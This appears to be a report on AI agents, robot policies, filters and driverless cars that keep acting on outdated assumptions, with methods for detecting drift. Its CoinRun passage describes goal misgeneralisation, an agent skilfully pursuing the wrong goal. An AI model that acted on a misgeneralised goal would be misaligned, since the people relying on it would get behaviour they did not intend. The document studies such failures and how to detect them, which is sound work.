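A single read-back could reveal the error in the calendar tests, but in other settings an agent can discover a change only by noticing that its decisions have started to turn out badly. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 256 episodes of this second kind.

In one episode, the agent plans production in a factory. For each order it sees figures such as the remaining hours of labour and the trend in the assembly line's output, and chooses one of four actions, from keeping the schedule to moving the order to another line. A hidden rule based on three of the figures determines which action is best. The agent can try invented cases to learn the rule. Partway through, a different figure replaces one of the three, and the effect of another reverses.

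The six models that had learned something useful lost an average of 26.9 points right after the change, on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. At the end, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

The researchers asked each agent which figures mattered and in which direction, once before the change and again at the end. They had removed the first answer from the context, so the agents couldn't copy it. The two answers were identical in 36.3% of 2,037 eligible episodes. The share was 12.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 21.9% for GPT-6 Sol and 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna.

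Identical answers don't always mean that an agent kept a rule it had learned. Llama 3.1 (8B) gave identical answers in a third of its episodes, although it had identified exactly the right figures before the change in only 0.4% of them. In such cases the agent was probably repeating a poor guess. The large drop in scores after the change is better evidence that agents kept using outdated rules.

The production example shows how an agent can keep part of an old rule. At first, falling output called for stronger action, but after the change it called for weaker action. GPT-6 Sol tried two cases that differed only in the output trend, and the results favoured stronger action when output was rising. It then received an order on a line with sharply falling output and chose the strongest action, which scored −0.33, compared with 0.50 for the best choice. At the end, it correctly identified the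 new figure but still gave the old direction for the output trend. Across all models, agents recognised 33.5% of the changes to which figures mattered, but only 10.8% of the reversals of direction.

Making agents try more cases raised the average from 34 to 54 different cases, but scores stayed about the same or fell. These trials help only if the agent chooses informative cases and interprets them correctly, whereas a read-back directly shows a missing participant.

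### Observations that don't change the next action

GPT-6 Sol made its mistake despite evidence it already had. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in embodied agents, which act in a simulated physical environment, in this case one described in text. In one example, an agent sees a knife on a table and then continues to search for a knife. No rule has changed, and the agent's assumption that it still needs to find a knife is only one step out of date.

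The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent ignored what it had just observed. To find out what the agent took to be true, they asked it a yes-or-no question at three points and compared the scores it gave to "yes" and "no". Before acting, the agent had no strong leaning. After acting but before seeing the result, it leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. After reading the result, it leaned slightly less that way but was still wrong on average.

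Because the researchers selected cases of neglect, the wrong final answer is unsurprising. The earlier measurement is more informative because it suggests that the agent formed an expectation from its own action and the observation was not enough to change it. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they added a correct description of the situation to the agent's history, its answers became correct and it completed more tasks.

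The researchers then had agents write down what they expected to happen, compare it with the observation and update a short description of the situation. This raised success by an average of 3.3 percentage points when the agents only received instructions, and by 10.4 points when the researchers also trained small models to do it. In a test with one small model, the method also reduced the total text per task by about a quarter, because the short description replaced the full history. But the model writes its "expectation" with the observation already in its prompt, so it isn't a true prediction.

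An agent may answer a probe question about a new interface correctly and still send the old call. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model moving through a simple grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three of the failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway. Similarly, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the calendar field was missing and still used it.

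## Controllers, robots and vehicles that follow an old model

A machine that moves has to rely on estimates, such as the height of a shelf or whether a junction is clear. Some controllers calculate these estimates with an explicit model, and their equations show exactly how an outdated model can keep producing high-confidence estimates. Many newer robots learn their movements from demonstrations instead, so researchers have to test them by changing the scene and watching what they do.

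### A filter that gives new measurements too little weight

The Kalman filter estimates a physical state, such as a position or a temperature, by combining noisy measurements with a model of how the state changes. For linear systems with additive noise, its estimates have the smallest expected squared error (Jiang, 2024, *A new framework for nonlinear Kalman filters*), but only while the model is right.

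Suppose a warehouse robot measures the height of a shelf, and its filter assumes that the shelf never moves. P is the variance of the current estimate, as the filter calculates it, and R is the variance of the measurement noise. Each measurement updates the estimate and its variance:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

new P = (1 − K) × P

K, the gain, is the weight of the new measurement. If R is 1 (a standard deviation of 1 cm) and the filter starts with no information about the height, P is 1/n after n measurements. After 100 measurements, the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.1 cm and gives the next measurement a weight of 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1%. This weight is right for a shelf that doesn't move, because it makes the estimate the average of all the measurements so far.

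Then workers raise the shelf by 5 cm. The filter keeps averaging old and new measurements, so after another 100 measurements the estimate is still 2.5 cm too low. The table leaves out random noise, and the next few paragraphs explain its last column.

| Measurements since the move | Error | Standard deviation the filter reports | Normalised innovation squared, next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
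| 0 | 5.0 cm | 0.10 cm | 24.8 |
| 10 | 4.5 cm | 0.10 cm | 20.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 cm | 0.07 cm | 6.2 |
| 900 | 0.5 cm | 0.03 cm | 0.2 |

The filter's reported uncertainty shrinks after the move. The filter calculates P from the noise level and the number of measurements, not their values, so it would report the same 0.07 cm if nobody had moved the shelf. The intervals around the shop's sales forecasts had the same fault.

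### The innovation test

The innovation is the difference between a measurement and the filter's prediction. If the model is right, the innovation has a variance of P + R, so an analyst can check its size with the normalised innovation squared, or NIS:

NIS = (measurement − old estimate)² / (P + R)

If the first measurement after the move gives exactly the new height, the NIS is 25 / 1.01, or about 24.8. With a correct model and normally distributed noise, the NIS exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time and 24.8 about once in 1.5 million measurements. That first measurement is therefore strong evidence of a change, but the filter gives it a weight of 1%.

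Mahler (2013) writes in *Divergence detectors for multitarget tracking algorithms* that filters tracking a moving object typically diverge, or lose the object, when their models differ too much from reality. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024) says that the loss of performance is often unpredictable, and lists the normalized innovation squared (NIS) among the usual checks. A NASA paper, *Filter Tuning Using the Chi-Squared Statistic*, uses a related statistic to judge whether the variances from a filter for the Aqua and Aura satellites are realistic.

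The test can miss an error that is small compared with the noise in one measurement. After 900 more measurements, the error is half a centimetre, still 16 times the reported standard deviation, but the NIS is only 0.2. Detecting such an error requires combining many innovations, as sequential tests do. A high NIS also doesn't show whether the shelf moved or somebody walking past the sensor caused a bad reading.

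Because bad readings are common, many filters discard any measurement whose NIS is above a limit, a step called gating. With a limit of 3.84, gating would also discard nearly all the evidence that the shelf had moved. The robot would accept only about 1 in 800 measurements taken after the move, and those would be the ones closest to the old height.

Gating also distorts the test, because the statistics leave out rejected measurements, as Or (2025) shows in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*. In this example, the accepted measurements have an average NIS of 0.76 instead of 1 if the shelf never moves, and their NIS still never exceeds 3.84 after a move. The share of rejected measurements is much more informative, because it jumps from 5% to more than 99% after the shelf moves.

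### What it costs to allow for change

Engineers can allow for changes in the state by adding process noise, a variance Q that increases P before each measurement. If Q is too small, the filter gives its model too much weight and lags behind the real state, as pytcl's *Kalman Filter Tuning Guide* explains. With Q at 0.01, the weight of a new measurement settles at 9.5% instead of shrinking towards zero. The 5 cm error then halves after 7 measurements rather than 100.

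The new filter's estimate is noisier whenever the shelf stays still. Its typical random error settles at 0.22 cm, while the original filter's had reached 0.10 cm after 100 measurements and was still falling. The new filter also reports a standard deviation of 0.31 cm, which overstates its error when the shelf never moves. Takayama, Urakubo and Tamaki (2021) found a similar problem in satellite positioning in cities. When the usable satellites were badly placed, extra process noise unnecessarily inflated the filter's estimate of its own error and worsened its performance.

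An adaptive filter is designed to avoid this drawback by raising the process noise only when the innovations are too large. Suppose the robot's filter resets P to 25 whenever the NIS exceeds 20. The first measurement after the move then gets a weight of 96%, and the estimate rises by 4.8 cm. But a single bad reading of the same size would have the same effect, and after ten good measurements the estimate would still be off by 0.45 cm. The same bad reading would have moved the original filter's estimate by only 0.05 cm. Waiting for three large innovations in a row would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would also slow the response to real changes.

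### A coin that was always on the right

A learned policy is a neural network that turns observations directly into actions. It usually has no separate estimate of the shelf's height, so operators have no innovation to check and may discover the policy's assumptions only when those assumptions fail.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a well-known early example from CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent learned by trial and error, with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. It started each level on the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent often missed it and continued skilfully to the end of the level.

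This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In the training levels, running to the right end and collecting the coin earned the same reward, so nobody could tell from a perfect score which of the two the agent had learned. More training of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right end.

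More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the error and then spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level. The resulting agent could collect coins anywhere in a level. It needed only enough variation to make the shortcut fail sometimes, not examples of every position.

### Robots that repeat memorised movements

Something similar happens with robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs), which receive camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output movements. Researchers often compare VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, but its test tasks are the same as its training tasks apart from tiny differences in where the objects start.

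*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three VLAs on four groups of ten tasks, with 50 attempts per task. It changed one thing at a time by moving the objects, rewording the instruction, or replacing the task with a different one using objects and actions from the training data. The table gives the range of average success rates across the four groups.

| Model | Original tasks | Objects moved | Instruction reworded | Different task |
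|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93–99% | 0% | 96–98% | 0% |
| π0 | 82–98% | 0% | 82–97% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 93–98% | 8–38% | 93–97% | 0–1% |

The third and fourth columns of results are best read together. A 97% success rate with reworded instructions doesn't show that a robot understands language, because a robot that ignored its instructions would do just as well. Such a robot would fail when the task changed, as all three did.

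π0.5's averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the group where it averaged 38% with moved objects, it succeeded at least 88% of the time on four tasks and never on the other six. How far an object moved mattered too. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 had some success up to 0.4.

The path of a robot's arm is better evidence that it is repeating a memorised movement than a low success rate, because a robot that fails might have reached for the new position and fumbled the grasp. Zhou and colleagues moved the target, replaced it with an unrelated object, removed it, or turned the instruction into gibberish, and the arm followed nearly the same path each time. In one example, a robot instructed to put salad dressing in a basket still did so when the instruction was changed to "xxx", and when alphabet soup stood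 in the dressing's place, it reached for the soup. These illustrations come from single tasks, so they don't measure how often robots repeat memorised movements.

### Cameras, starting poses and replaced targets

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the same month, tested ten models against seven kinds of change. The effects were uneven.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
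|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Camera viewpoint | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37% | 7% | 50% |
| Object layout | 77% | 70% | 34% |
| Instruction wording | 82% | 61% | 72% |
| Background | 92% | 79% | 80% |

A change of camera viewpoint resembles what happens when somebody bumps a camera in a factory. The same spot in the image now corresponds to a different place on the table, so the movement that used to be right for a given image is wrong. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the arm. After such changes, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for the version without one.

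The scores for object layout are far higher than the zeros in LIBERO-PRO, partly because some of the layout tests only added irrelevant objects and left the target where it was. Several models coped well with the extra objects but did much worse when the target moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the objects were rather than what they were.

The researchers also tested whether the robots used their instructions. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the group of tasks with varied objects, but much worse on long tasks. When they changed the target from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

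But the robots did more than replay a recording. When the researchers replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero as well, which wouldn't happen if the arm needed no images. However, black frames are also very unfamiliar, so they might disrupt a network in other ways. With only the external camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. It is more accurate to say that the robots use some visual cues to carry out a movement, but choose the movement from the familiar layout of the scene.

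As in CoinRun, more varied training helped. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes, and its overall score rose from 68% to 80%. On tests with changed viewpoints, its score rose from 56% to 93%, but on tests with changed starting poses, it rose only from 22% to 30%. The same software generated both the training and test scenes, so a robot in a real kitchen might gain less.

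### Newer robot tests

By October 2026, the best models did much better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8% for a world action model, which predicts how the scene will develop as well as what to do. That was 2.1 percentage points higher than π0.5's rate. The model reached 96.2% with changed starting poses, the hardest test for several of the 2025 models. According to the paper, its method doesn't by itself solve the problem of changed viewpoints or large rearrangements of objects.

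In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven VLAs through 93,800 attempts with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Success averaged 79% to 97% without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them. Most of the disturbances, such as blurred images, worsen the robot's information without changing what it should do, so these figures measure general robustness more than outdated assumptions.

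Delays in carrying out commands are more relevant here than the other disturbances, because they make each movement respond to a slightly outdated scene. With delays, the models kept on average 48% of their normal success rate, compared with 70% when some commands were lost.

The study also indicates that language affects how VLAs move, even if it doesn't reliably determine which object the arm reaches for. Adding a distracting instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to less than 1% of its normal rate, even in the mildest version, while five other models kept 60% to 73% of theirs.

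Newer papers also report that second problem. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), researchers changed "pear" to "peach" in an instruction without changing the scene, and the arm reached for the original fruit in all ten attempts. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found such errors in simulation and on real robots, and reduced them with a method that strengthens the instruction's influence while the robot is running. The method works best when the robot already has the necessary skill. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that it raised π0.5's success rate only from 6.5% to 10.8% on a set of tasks with unfamiliar objects. The paper also describes the opposite error, in which the instruction overrides what the camera shows.

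All these tests change the scene before the robot starts, or disturb its inputs and commands. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) instead changes what the robot sees partway through a task, so its first view of the scene becomes outdated. Across about 196,000 simulated attempts by six models, changing the conditions that a task depended on hurt performance far more than making the scene visually ambiguous. Another 200 attempts with a real robot arm showed broadly the same trends.

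### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some blocked other Waymo cars, according to a comment from Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law.

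Waymo had given its cars a rule for dark traffic signals, though an onlooker might have concluded that they couldn't cope with one. The cars were to treat the junction as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The trouble came from a support procedure in which a car at a dark traffic light sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that its plan is safe, and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

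A backlog of this kind can build up quickly. Suppose 40 remote workers each answer one request a minute. At 30 requests a minute, every car gets an answer almost immediately. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes. (These numbers are invented. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country in March 2026.)

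The outdated assumption was that only a few cars would need help at once. It probably became outdated as Waymo's fleet grew, and the temporary power cut exposed it. A test with one car at one dark signal wouldn't have found the problem.

Waymo's explanation may be incomplete. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed, which could have cut some cars off from remote help no matter how long the queue was.

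According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

SFCTA counts more than 1,500 stalled cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes in Waymo's data. The number of cars may be lower, because one car can stop more than once. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

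During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park. Afterwards, it updated the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. In March, it told city supervisors that it had changed how it responds to power cuts and improved its staffing for major incidents. Fewer requests for confirmation should shorten the queue, but they also remove a check when a car's plan is wrong.

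### Safe stopping and obsolete procedure

A car that stops because it can't confirm that a junction is clear is doing what its designers intended, and this is a sensible precaution when only one car stops and its request for help is answered quickly. The hazard lights and the request also signal uncertainty, unlike the shelf filter's shrinking error. A more typical symptom of an outdated assumption would be a car that drove through a junction where the traffic lights were out as if it still had a green light.

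A bystander can't tell a cautious stop from a fault in the driving software. Operators can tell them apart from the car's records, which should show when it requested help, when the answer came and what it did next. If the car requested help promptly and drove on correctly once it had an answer, the support procedure was at fault. If it stopped without requesting help, or stayed put after getting permission to go, engineers should examine the driving software and the connection.

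The length of each stop also matters, because a car that stops as a precaution can obstruct traffic if it stays there for ten minutes rather than ten seconds. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic.

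## Statistical monitoring for outdated assumptions

The innovation test compares a filter's prediction with each new measurement. Operators can check other prediction models in much the same way once they know the outcomes. Until then, they can only compare new inputs and outputs with old ones, which gives weaker evidence of an outdated assumption.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Suppose a hospital's model gives every discharged patient a 10% risk of returning within a month, and 15% of them return. The AUC could miss this error. A more direct check divides the gap by its typical random size:

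z = (observed rate − predicted rate) / √(predicted rate × (1 − predicted rate) / number of patients)

With 400 patients, z is 0.05 / 0.015, or 3.3. If the model is right, a gap this large in either direction occurs in about 1 in 1,000 comparisons. With 100 patients, z is 0.05 / 0.03, or 1.7, and the same gap occurs by chance in about 1 in 10 comparisons.

The analyst should group patients by discharge date and leave out anyone discharged less than a month ago, because their outcome isn't known yet. Picking out the weeks with the most returns would be a mistake, because even a perfect model's predictions look too low in those weeks (the forecaster's dilemma).

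The formula also assumes that patients return independently of one another, but a stomach virus on a ward can send many back at once. If such clusters make the variance four times as large, z for 400 patients falls from 3.3 to 1.7, as if there were only 100 patients.

Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. A hospital that checks a new group every week and reacts to any z beyond 2 in either direction will have at least one false alarm in most years. With a limit of 3.3, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% a year.

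An overall rate can also hide a problem in a small group. Suppose only 4 of the courier's 100 trips cross the river. After the bridge closes, the expected number of late vans rises from 10 to about 13, which gives a z of only 1.1. But at least three of the four river crossings will probably be late, which would happen by chance less than once in 250 times. Monitoring each area separately would reveal this. But with 20 areas and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is 18%.

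### Calibration slope and runs of errors

The average prediction can be right even when most individual predictions are wrong. Suppose the hospital's model gives half its patients a 5% risk and the other half 15%, but 8% and 12% return. The overall rate is still 10%, as predicted. To find the error, an analyst can calculate the calibration slope by fitting

log-odds of returning = a + b × predicted log-odds,

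where b is the slope. A well-calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. Here the predicted log-odds of the two groups differ by 1.21 and the actual log-odds by 0.45, so the slope is 0.37. The model exaggerates the differences between patients.

Estimating the slope takes more data than estimating the average. With 400 patients, the slope's 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, which barely excludes 1. With 100 patients, the interval easily includes 1. A hospital might therefore check the average every week but the slope only every few months. When every prediction is the same, as in the courier example, the slope can't be calculated.

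A run of errors with the same sign is another clue, as it was for the shop's sales forecasts. For yes-or-no outcomes, the analyst has to look at weekly totals, because individual errors often share a sign by chance. If each patient's risk of returning is correctly predicted as 10%, ten patients in a row will all stay away 35% of the time, which gives ten errors with the same sign. Weekly totals fall above and below a correct prediction about equally often, so a long run on one side is suspicious. This check ignores the size of the errors, so a week with 11 returns instead of the predicted 10 counts as much as a week with 25.

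### The CUSUM algorithm

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses the size of the evidence as well as its direction, and it doesn't require the analyst to choose a time window. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. To detect a rise in the rate of returns from 10% to 15%, the hospital would take these steps:

1. Set the sum S to 0.
2. When a patient's outcome becomes known, add ln(0.15 / 0.10), or 0.41, if the patient returned. Otherwise add ln(0.85 / 0.90), or −0.06.
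3. If S is below 0, set it to 0.
4. If S has reached the threshold, raise an alarm. If not, go back to step 2 for the next patient.

The amounts in step 2 measure how much better a rate of 15% explains the outcome than a rate of 10%. While the true rate is 10%, S falls by an average of 0.011 per patient before any reset, so it keeps returning to zero. At 15%, it rises by an average of 0.012. Without the reset in step 3, a good year would build up a large negative sum, which would delay the alarm if the rate later rose.

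A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The figures below are approximate averages.

| Threshold | Patients between false alarms | Patients until the alarm, if the rate rises to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,700 | 180 |
| 4 | 5,300 | 260 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 340 |

Each step up in the threshold roughly triples the time between false alarms and adds about 80 patients to the detection delay. A hospital with 100 discharges a week and a threshold of 4 would have about one false alarm a year. It would detect the rise after two to three weeks of discharges, plus the month it takes to learn each outcome.

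A CUSUM works best for the change it was designed to find. If the rate rises only to 12%, the CUSUM with a threshold of 4 takes about 900 patients to raise an alarm. A model whose predictions were always two points too low would set it off just as often, so the analyst should correct any old bias first. Detecting a fall in the rate requires a second CUSUM. If predictions vary between patients, the analyst replaces 0.10 with each patient's own prediction, and 0.15 with the probability obtained by raising the odds of that prediction by the same proportion.

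### Betting against an unchanged world

A conformal test martingale is useful when nobody can specify the size of the change in advance. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version and extends it.

The analyst scores how unusual each case is, for example by the size of its prediction error. The conformal p-value of a new case is the share of scores, including its own, that are larger than its score, with ties broken at random. If a new error is larger than 95% of the old ones, its p-value is about 0.05. As long as nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

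An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the p-values won't be even. After each case, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + e × (p − 0.5),

where the gambler chooses e = −1, 0 or 1 before seeing p. With e = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If the p-values really are even, the average factor is 1, and no strategy based on past cases can expect a profit. A martingale is a process with this property. Prinster and colleagues use a strategy that spreads the wealth over the three bets.

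An alarm goes off when the wealth reaches a chosen level c. If nothing has changed, the probability that this *ever* happens is at most 1/c. With c = 100, the hospital could check after every patient for decades and still have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm. Weekly z tests with a fixed limit don't have this guarantee.

Suppose that after a change, every new error is larger than the median old error, and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A gambler who starts at 1 and always chooses e = −1 reaches 100 after about 21 cases.

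The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning the data would be equally likely in any order. Independent cases from an unchanging distribution satisfy this. The courier's trips don't quite satisfy it, because slow winter trips come one after another. An alarm in December might therefore reflect only the season. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, not missed changes, and a change that doesn't alter the distribution of the scores will go unnoticed.

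### The weighted version

Covariate shift also breaks exchangeability, even when it does no harm. Prinster and colleagues showed this with data from an American survey of medical spending. They changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction intervals were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. After the change they did so slightly more often, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm.

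WATCH avoids this by giving the old cases new weights. A classifier trained to tell recent inputs from old ones estimates how much more common each kind of input has become. If evening trips have doubled as a share of all trips, each old evening trip counts twice as much when the analyst calculates new p-values. In the survey test, this adjustment prevented the unnecessary alarms, kept the intervals close to their 90% target and made them narrower.

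The weighted martingale has the same 1/c limit on false alarms, but under different assumptions. P(y | x) must stay the same, and the estimated weights must be correct. A new case may depend on which cases came before it, but must not depend on their order. The first four versions of the paper left out this condition about order, and the fifth gives a counterexample with three observations. According to Prinster and colleagues, the correction doesn't affect their experiments, because the kind of shift they tested meets the condition automatically.

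In practice, nobody knows the exact weights, so an alarm can mean either concept drift or that the new inputs are too unfamiliar for the classifier to estimate their weights well. To distinguish these cases, WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children but patients' ages stay the same, the main martingale raises an alarm while the input martingale stays low, which suggests concept drift. If both martingales rise, Prinster and colleagues diagnose an extreme covariate shift, although a simultaneous change in the inputs and in P(y | x) could produce the same pattern.

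The table shows how many cases each method needed to detect concept drift in three datasets. All the methods had a false-alarm limit of 1% over an unlimited period. The last column is for an earlier method that tests directly whether the prediction intervals miss too often.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Standard martingale | Earlier test of interval errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 475–537 |
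| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603–608 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803–813 |

The weights make almost no difference to the speed of detection. Their benefit is fewer alarms about harmless shifts.

A long quiet period can leave the gambler with very little wealth, which then has to recover before it can reach c. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by starting a new gambler with each case and adding up their wealth. It will eventually raise a false alarm, but an operator can choose how long this takes on average. With that average set to 20,000 cases, the weighted version's delays fell to 102, 156 and 143 cases. An existing method with a comparable false-alarm rate took 111, 154 and 193, so the weighted version was clearly faster on only one of the three datasets.

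These delays are measured in cases with known outcomes. A lender that learns about defaults after a year would have to add that year to each delay.

### Tests on inputs and outputs

Before any outcomes arrive, an operator can use a two-sample test to compare recent inputs with a reference sample from a time when the model worked well. For a single number, such as a patient's age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. To test many inputs together, the operator can train a classifier to tell the samples apart. If it does better than chance on cases it wasn't trained on, the inputs have changed.

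With enough data, these tests detect changes too small to matter. At the usual 5% level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a gap of about 6 percentage points with 1,000 cases in each sample, and about 0.6 points with 100,000. If the courier's evening trips rise from 20% to 22% of the total and each sample has 10,000 trips, z is 3.5. The change is real, but the model's predictions for evening trips may be as accurate as before.

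Testing many inputs adds false alarms. If a model has 50 unrelated inputs and the operator tests each at the 1% level, at least one will cause a false alarm in about 40% of checks. A limit of 0.02% per input reduces this to about 1%, but real changes then have to be larger to be detected.

An operator can instead run the test on the model's outputs. This needs only one test, and it ignores changes in inputs that don't affect the predictions. For example, it would have detected the jump in sepsis alerts during COVID-19. Like the input tests, though, it can't detect pure concept drift.

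### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Operators can't tell from a shift in the inputs whether accuracy has fallen, or by how much. One simple estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, but this is too high by however much the model is overconfident.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a better method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). The analyst takes old cases with known answers and sets a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate on the new cases.

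Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 cases a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.60, and 20% of its old answers were wrong. A threshold between the two values puts 20% of the old cases below it, matching the error rate.

| | Old cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.95 | 800 | 600 |
| Confidence of 0.60 | 200 | 400 |
| Average confidence | 88% | 81% |
| Accuracy estimated by ATC | 80% | 60% |
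| Actual accuracy | 80% | 50% |

ATC sets its threshold using the model's actual error rate before the change, so it corrects for overconfidence the model already had but not for overconfidence the change adds. Here the model makes more errors at high confidence than before, and ATC's accuracy estimate is 10 points too high.

In Garg and colleagues' experiments, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The tests mostly covered changes in the inputs, such as distorted images, new versions of old datasets and subtypes missing from the training data. Like average confidence, ATC would miss the bridge closure, because the closure doesn't change the courier's confidence values.

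Operators can also use several past shifts to estimate how much accuracy falls as the inputs move away from the old data. This approach requires known answers from all those shifts, and the next shift may not follow the same pattern. Garg and colleagues found a real-world dataset on which it failed.

They also proved that no method can estimate accuracy for every kind of shift. Without restrictions on the model, the new accuracy can be calculated only if an assumption about the shift determines the new P(y | x). The earlier pneumonia example shows why. At first, 1% of patients have pneumonia and 10.8% of all patients cough. Then the share who cough rises to 18% for an unknown reason.

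If the change in coughing is label shift, so that 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of others still cough, 10% of patients now have pneumonia. If it is covariate shift, so that a coughing patient still has an 8% chance of pneumonia, only about 1.6% have it. A classifier that labels everyone healthy is therefore right 90% of the time under label shift and about 98.4% of the time under covariate shift, even though the coughing data and the classifier's outputs are the same in both cases.

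### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good drift test produces mostly false alarms if real shifts are rare. Suppose one check in 500 takes place during a real shift, and the test detects 90% of real shifts and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The expected results for 50,000 checks are as follows.

| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real shift | 100 | 90 |
| No shift | 49,900 | 499 |
| Total | 50,000 | 589 |

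Only 90 of the 589 alarms, or 15%, are true. With one check a day, an operator would get an alarm about every 85 days and would usually find nothing wrong. If half of the real shifts were harmless, fewer than 8% of the alarms would indicate a harmful shift.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make 64% of the alarms true if the test still detected 90% of real shifts, but in practice a stricter limit makes the test miss more of them. The operator can instead repeat the test on new data after an alarm and act only if the second result agrees. Repeating it on the same sample would only reproduce the same chance result. If the two results were independent, 94% of confirmed alarms would be true, and the detection rate would fall from 90% to 81%.

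The lack of an alarm is evidence only against the kinds of change that the test can detect. In this example, fewer than 1 in 4,000 checks without an alarm miss a shift. But this figure assumes that the test detects 90% of shifts, which no input test can do for pure concept drift.

### Official guidance

Official bodies have published little practical advice on which tests to use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls best practices for monitoring "nascent". The report focuses on generative AI and draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 250 participants. The barriers it lists include detecting drift and the lack of reliable, timely outcomes. Participants also wanted to know how often to monitor and what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly. The report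 doesn't recommend particular tests.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asking how manufacturers and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in use, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they detect changes in inputs and outputs. The request notes that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The comment period ended on 1 December 2025. The document is explicitly not guidance, and it treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. This is unhelpful for anyone choosing a test, because a test on inputs can detect only some of these changes.

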